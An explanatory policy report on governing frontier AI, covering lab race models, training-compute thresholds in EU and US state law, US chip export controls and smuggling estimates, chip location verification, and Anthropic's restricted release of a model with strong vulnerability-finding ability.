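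The prize is also hard to observe. In Gan's model, its effect depends on its size relative to the business a lab would keep anyway. If the prize makes up a quarter of the total instead of half, and the reward for speed stays the same, the racing risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it makes up three-quarters, labs race at the maximum and the risk is 81 percent. Growing AI revenues could therefore ease the race by giving every company more to lose, or intensify it if investors expect most future revenue to go to the leader. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario and does not claim to have estimated them from any lab's behaviour.

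Race models fit states even less well. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government is many people playing their own games, and that a four-year election cycle can favour choices that harm the country in the long run. A model with two rational states may show that a moratorium is in both countries' interest, even though proposing one would be too politically risky for either leader.

The experiment with people comes closest to evidence about behaviour, but it differs from the real case because a participant who played Unsafe risked setbacks only for themselves. The study therefore can't show whether people hold back when a disaster would fall on everyone, which is the situation the arguments for restraint rely on. Participants could also see their rival's last choice and accumulated risk. Companies can see a competitor's releases but very little of its precautions, so if they imitate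 each other as the participants seem to have done, they are more likely to copy a rival's speed than its precautions.

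## Training-compute thresholds in law

The EU and three US states decide which frontier AI models to regulate using a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it is roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

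Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Small developers are also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, because training at that scale is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, add that compute correlates with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than other inputs. They treat it as a first filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny but doesn't establish that any of them is dangerous.

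### What crossing the line requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

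The EU threshold dates from 2023, and several governments have wanted to change it. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can revise the number without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The first substantive amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring and credit assessment. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

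The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted it. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois' will follow in January 2027. All three distinguish a "frontier developer", which has trained a model above the threshold, from a "large frontier developer", which also has annual revenue above $500 million. The compute total includes later modifications to a model as well as its original training run, as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes for California.

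Most of the demanding duties fall on large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists those in Illinois. From January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, file a report before deploying a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum.

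No federal law backs up the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a federal order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. An order of December 2025 had created a task force to challenge state AI laws. If Congress or the courts overrode the state laws, the United States would have no binding compute threshold for safety duties.

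### How many models cross it

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, and another 22 that might be. To forecast how fast that number will grow, Kumar and Manning first estimate that the world's supply of AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower given three times the weight. They assume that 40 percent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They also assume that the largest model each year uses between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute.

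The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of the compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues, randomly draw models in each size range until that range's compute is used up, and count how many exceed each threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

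| End of year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals, while the last covers only one year's models. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028, compared with 15 above a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run.

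The forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models follows almost directly from its assumptions. It assumes that models near the top always get about 90 percent of training compute and that the largest model's share always comes from the same range, so more compute makes those models bigger but not more numerous. The number would rise if more developers reached the frontier, because each run would then take a smaller share. Halving the largest model's share would roughly double the number of models near it. The historical numbers were less steady than the forecast. In Epoch AI's data, 7 models were within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

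The ranges from Kumar and Manning's model contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence about the future because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Later counts are a better test. They forecast 23 AI models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI found 24. By mid-2025, when its list ends, Epoch AI had confirmed 33, which already reached the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year. Some of the 22 uncertain models probably belong in the total too. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. This is compatible with the forecast of about 32 new models that year but far too vague to confirm it.

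Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2027 are 10 and 80 models. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

These counts also differ from what a regulator would count. They include some models that are available only outside the regulator's territory, which makes the totals too high. But they may also miss regulated models, because outsiders seldom know about models that a company never releases, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's rules may reach those. Even when outsiders know about a model, they often can't measure its training compute. When a developer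 doesn't disclose enough detail, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. In a test, this method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. Regulators therefore rely on developers to report their own compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check it.

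### A regulator that doesn't grow

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If it stays that size and the median forecast is right, it will have about two models per person at the end of 2026 and nearly five at the end of 2028, or more than eight at the top of the forecast range. To keep the 2026 ratio under the median forecast, it would need to grow to about 77 people by the end of 2028.

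This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because developers retire old models and often use the same safety procedures for several new ones. But more capable models also need more testing, and the AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the UK's equivalent body began with £100 million, over double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two of the Office's staff had moved there within a year.

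Illinois avoids part of this constraint by making developers hire auditors and pay fees to the state, so its capacity to check compliance can grow with the number of developers. The state still has to judge the quality of the audits.

### Dangerous models below the line

A fixed threshold can also cover too little. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, gradually brings dangerous capabilities below it. Suppose a capability needs C FLOP today and algorithmic progress divides that requirement by g every year. After t years it needs C/gᵗ, so it falls to a threshold T after

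t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table shows how quickly the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall at those two rates and at one in between.

| Compute needed | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
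| 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

Illinois' governor signed the state's law in July 2026, but its main duties start 18 months later. A capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the legal threshold, when the law was signed would by then need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a fifth of the threshold) at the slowest of these rates and 2 × 10²³ at the fastest.

Estimates of g vary so widely partly because researchers define a given level of capability in different ways. Some measure how much compute a model needs to predict text equally well, which mostly captures better model designs and training methods. Others measure how much it needs to reach the same score on a test of coding or science. This also captures better training data, fine-tuning and lessons copied from stronger models, so they tend to find faster progress. The choice of test matters too. Epoch AI finds that the price of running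 a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware contributes to that fall, so it doesn't measure g, but the range shows how much the result can depend on the level chosen.

Poor data widen the range further. Suppose g is really 10, and researchers estimate it from two equally capable models released a year apart. If their compute figures are each wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, their estimate of g will be 2.5 or 40.

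This uncertainty is a reason for regulators to plan for the faster rates. With reviews of the threshold every two years, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls between reviews by a factor of 9 when g is 3 and by a factor of 3,600 when g is 60.

### Reasoning at run time and distillation

A developer can also make a model more capable after training, without adding to its training compute, by letting it use more compute on each task. Current "reasoning" models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. A simpler way is to have a model try many times. If it solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. This helps most when the user can easily recognise a correct answer, as when the task is to write a program that breaks into a test computer.

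*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for the use of models after training, finds that existing thresholds don't count the compute used at that stage. The EU and state laws can still apply to a reasoning model if its training compute alone exceeds the threshold, but they don't cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous only with long reasoning. Epoch AI no longer tries to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, which shows how much the link between training compute and capability has weakened.

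Users must pay for run-time compute on every task, which limits mass misuse by people with little money. Barnett also notes that dangerous amounts of reasoning may be feasible only on large clusters of chips, which governments can monitor more easily. The expense is much less of an obstacle to someone who needs to find only one serious flaw in a power company's software.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model trained on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one, but that compute doesn't appear in the weaker model's total. Counting the compute that produced the answers would barely help. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so 100 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, only 2 percent of the EU threshold.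 Training the stronger model may have taken a thousand times as much.

A distilled model is often worse than its teacher outside the tasks it copied, so a low compute figure is still some evidence of how broadly capable it is. That figure is much weaker evidence of whether the model can perform a specific dangerous task.

### Moving the threshold

France and Germany prefer a higher fixed threshold, which would reduce the regulator's workload and make it clear to developers whether the rules apply to them. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. But a higher threshold would exempt models from scrutiny just as algorithmic progress makes models of that size more capable, and it would go out of date like the current one.

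A relative threshold changes automatically with the compute used to train the largest model. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator identifies the largest existing model and covers every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of its compute. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ in a year. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered now and exempt next year, although it would be no safer.

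Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run would give developers less certainty, because a rival's run could change their obligations. Fixing the threshold for three months at a time would help only if developers could finish a run within that period. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. If it missed a very large run, it would set the threshold too low and cover too many models. A developer could raise the threshold and exempt smaller competitors by exaggerating its compute, though it would have little reason to.

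A threshold has to rise to keep the workload stable, but fall to keep covering a dangerous capability. Suppose two thresholds start at 10²⁵. After two years, one that rises fivefold a year with the frontier is at 2.5 × 10²⁶. One that falls to track a fixed capability, with g at only 3, is at 1.1 × 10²⁴, about 225 times lower. Kumar and Manning leave open which is better, since that depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute level or from its position relative to the frontier. For cyberattacks, position may matter more, because defenders with better models can find and fix flaws first. For help with building a biological weapon, the absolute level probably matters more, because better AI would not quickly get everyone vaccinated.

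### Testing capabilities, or regulating companies

A rule triggered by a model's capabilities addresses the danger directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes existing safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which certain capabilities call for stronger security and limits on deployment. Under such a rule, a model that showed dangerous capabilities in testing would be covered however little compute was used to train it. But its developer would know that only after training it. The test result can also depend on how hard the testers try, which tools they give the model and how long they let it reason, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to test badly.

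*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. This definition accounts for run-time reasoning, which training compute doesn't measure. But it would exempt a dangerous model that is more than a year behind, and writing it into law would require agreement on which benchmarks count and how much computing power a model may use on them.

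Testing every model would be impractical, so capability triggers still need a way to choose which models to test. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping compute thresholds for that purpose. The EU's rules come close to this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it poses systemic risk. CSIS contrasts this power with the approach of the US bills. The power closes the legal gap for dangerous small models, but a unit of 36 people still has to find them among far more harmless ones. Developers of small models also can't be sure in advance that they are exempt.

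Rules that apply to companies are more predictable than rules that apply to models. Auditors can check revenue far more easily than training compute, and changing the training method doesn't directly change a company's revenue. The state laws also count the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting into several companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows this for California. Regulating companies would also reduce the workload. The 33 models in Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, so the EU's evaluation unit would have three people per developer instead of about one per model.

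The state laws capture only some of these advantages, because their revenue test applies on top of the compute test. A rich company that has trained only models below 10²⁶ FLOP is exempt. A start-up that has spent billions of investors' money on a larger model but has little revenue yet is exempt from the heavier duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* also discusses a threshold based on research spending, which would cover both companies. It would keep covering the biggest spenders even as each capability became cheaper to reach, although companies could try to reclassify research spending as something else.

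No company-based threshold deals well with a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A threshold low enough to cover that developer would also cover thousands of harmless businesses. Such developers are rare while dangerous capabilities need 10²⁶ FLOP, but they become more common as the compute requirement falls. Company-based thresholds therefore work best for risks that arise first at the frontier, such as losing control of the most capable systems, and worst for misuse of capabilities that many others can already afford to copy.

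## Controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips limit who can get the hardware to train or run large models. They act earlier than compute thresholds, which determine which developers must follow safety rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls need only a handful of suppliers to cooperate, but they must prevent evasion by far more buyers and intermediaries.

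### Why a few suppliers can withhold the best chips

An AI chip combines processors, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Japanese companies supply other essential tools and materials. US rules cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can restrict chips that never enter the United States. Barnett points out that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a rival supply chain is unlikely to appear soon.

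A buyer needs every input, so withholding one can be enough to stop it. But if several companies make the same input, all of them must refuse to sell it. Suppose each supplier independently complies with the controls with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all three memory makers comply is then 0.86, while the probability that ASML complies is 0.95. A buyer who needs both HBM and EUV machines can get them only if both restrictions fail, which has a probability of about 0.7 percent. Real restrictions fail more often than this, partly because buyers find substitutes. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes chips without EUV by using older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which produce coarser circuits at higher cost.

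The controls are weaker once a chip leaves the supplier. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, notes that they govern sales but don't verify where chips end up. Leaks do less damage with chips than with AI models, because a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Chip controls are therefore closer to an additive measure than to a weakest-link one, and can still work when many people break them.

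### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, restrict more chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | US extends its limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | US restricts HBM and further equipment | Tighter |
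| April 2025 | US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | US lifts its restrictions on the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | US agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The 2022 rules applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the computing power but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The October 2023 revision extended the rules to chips like the H800, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025, according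 to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The Netherlands began keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China in 2019. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. Even with only three governments involved, Chinese chipmakers had months to stock up before the new rules took effect.

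The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a much broader scheme, would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports almost everywhere. Industry and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

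### What China can buy now

The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that the US government has agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. It belongs to the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's main line in 2025. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The US government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Quartz (2026) reports a limit of 75,000 chips per approved company, which allows at most 750,000 chips with ten approved companies.

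Few of those chips have reached Chinese data centres. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, states that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The Chinese government has recently restricted the supply of this type of chip more than the American government has.

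### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. The estimate averages two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of all diversion. The median result is 530,000.
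- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. The median result is 700,000.

The first calculation relies heavily on two cases. Alleged diversion by employees of the server maker Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the 282,000, and chips apparently missing from data centres of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for another 111,000. Prosecutors value the servers in the Supermicro case at $2.5 billion, but the only ones they explicitly say in their indictment reached China were worth $510 million. The assumed detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

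Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how countries record trade could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

Smuggling seems to be growing. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Most of that increase came from smugglers moving to more powerful chips, as the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. The research firm SemiAnalysis now puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power to run about a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of servers and cooling.

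Even so, smuggling has not cancelled out the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China had about 9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Without them, it would have had about 6 percent.

### A large gap in compute and a smaller one in models

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. China's total is higher if it includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. With that included, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million worldwide.

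China's domestic chip production adds little so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. About 510,000 of them are likely to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

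The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than these figures suggest. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a sevenfold shortage corresponds to about 15 months of growth, yet the best Chinese open-weight model trails by only six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The comparison is rough because a country's total compute doesn't determine the size of its largest training run, and one index can't measure every ability. Efficient methods and distillation from American models probably explain some of the difference. If so, chip controls limit how many capable systems China can train and run more than they limit how capable its best system is.

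### Did the controls buy a lead or build a competitor?

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the controls secured a lasting lead over China. SMIC cannot get the equipment to make finer circuits, and Huawei cannot make up for weak chips by producing more of them. Under assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei, the Council forecast that the company's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

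Opponents of the controls argue that they gave Chinese companies a reason to build substitutes and to get more out of the hardware they had. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Its production has also beaten expectations. The Council generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks it made that many. However, much of that output used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so it is weak evidence that China can replace foreign suppliers.

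Both accounts can be partly right, because blocking Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers and money, while blocking lithography machines and HBM limits what it can make with that money. Selling China H200s while withholding chipmaking equipment would therefore slow substitution, but would immediately give Chinese developers more compute.

Huawei's output in 2027 will be one of the best tests of the controls, because Epoch AI expects its stockpiles of foreign parts to run out in 2026. If its output then grows faster than Nvidia's using Chinese-made parts, substitution is succeeding. If its share drops towards 1 percent, the equipment and memory controls are working. It would still be unclear how much of any success by Huawei the controls had caused, since China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before they began. Current sales are weak evidence of what customers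 prefer, because Beijing limits imports. If both governments allowed H200 sales for a year or two and Chinese companies went back to Nvidia, this would suggest that Huawei's sales had depended on the restrictions.

### A small share can still be a large number

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. This concentration makes most chips easy to find, but preventing a dangerous training run depends on whether the remaining untracked chips are enough to carry one out. Barnett makes this point about a possible future agreement to halt large training runs.

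Smugglers may have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, or 3 percent of the world total. A quarter of these chips working together for three months could match the largest known training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes that an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, a typical rate for training, and so performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The comparison only illustrates scale, because the chips have many owners and nobody could easily combine them.

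The amount of untracked compute grows with the industry. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone is on course to add 23 million in 2026. If the untracked share fell from 3 to 2 percent over the year, the untracked amount would still rise from 660,000 to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Algorithmic progress adds to the problem by reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

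Distributed training would weaken a scheme that covers only large clusters. Training normally uses one cluster because the chips must constantly exchange data. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places each train their own copy of a model and combine their results from time to time, so slower connections are enough. If inspectors ignored clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s, forty clusters just below that limit could together match the largest known training run in a year, with each performing about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If coordination wasted half of their work, it would take eighty.

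Barnett lists several responses, including limits on the total memory of unmonitored clusters, searches for suspicious patterns of data traffic, and a lower size threshold for monitoring. A lower threshold would bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Each improvement in distributed training would therefore make the same level of assurance more expensive and intrusive well before it made monitoring impossible.

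### Locating chips

Location verification would show governments when chips leave their approved sites. In one version, a chip sends a signed reply to a request from a server at a known location, and the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from less than 1,500 km away. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in under about 27 milliseconds. The method works only if the chip's signing key stays secret, and it can't show who is using the chip.

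The US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not put this in writing, but it had built location-verification technology by December 2025.

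The Chip Security Act became part of the House's annual defence bill in December 2026 (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and would let it choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that operators could move chips before a scheduled inspection, a problem nuclear inspectors avoid by arriving at short notice. The requirement would also apply only to later exports and transfers, so it would not cover chips that smugglers have already delivered.

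### Renting chips through the cloud

A government can also let foreign customers rent computing power without owning the chips. The hardware then stays in a few large data centres, whose operators can check who their customers are and cut them off. This is an advantage over selling chips, which a supplier can't take back.

Until November 2026, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 760 H100s, which can perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting work between sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The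 US Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but it exempted US-based companies.

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, so the rule is already having some effect. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move more of their training to China. They would then have less compute if they couldn't replace what they lost, but the move would also increase demand for smuggled chips and shift training runs from data centres that the United States can regulate to ones it can't inspect.

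## Withholding a dangerous model

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model. A company that has already trained one can still limit who uses it by keeping the weights on its own computers and choosing its customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It needed nobody's permission, but how long that ability stayed scarce depended on other developers, as with any weakest-link measure.

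### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, and it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

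Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

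The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. In October, Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme through which security professionals can apply to use its best models with fewer requests blocked. By then, Anthropic was mostly withholding particular uses of its models rather than whole models.

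### How far ahead the model was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

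The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations Epoch AI tracked, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's credits also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

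This pattern favours withholding Mythos Preview. Defenders could already search for flaws with public models, while attackers were left without the skill at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead, writing working exploits. Withholding it also disadvantages defenders somewhat, because a working exploit helps them confirm that a flaw is real.

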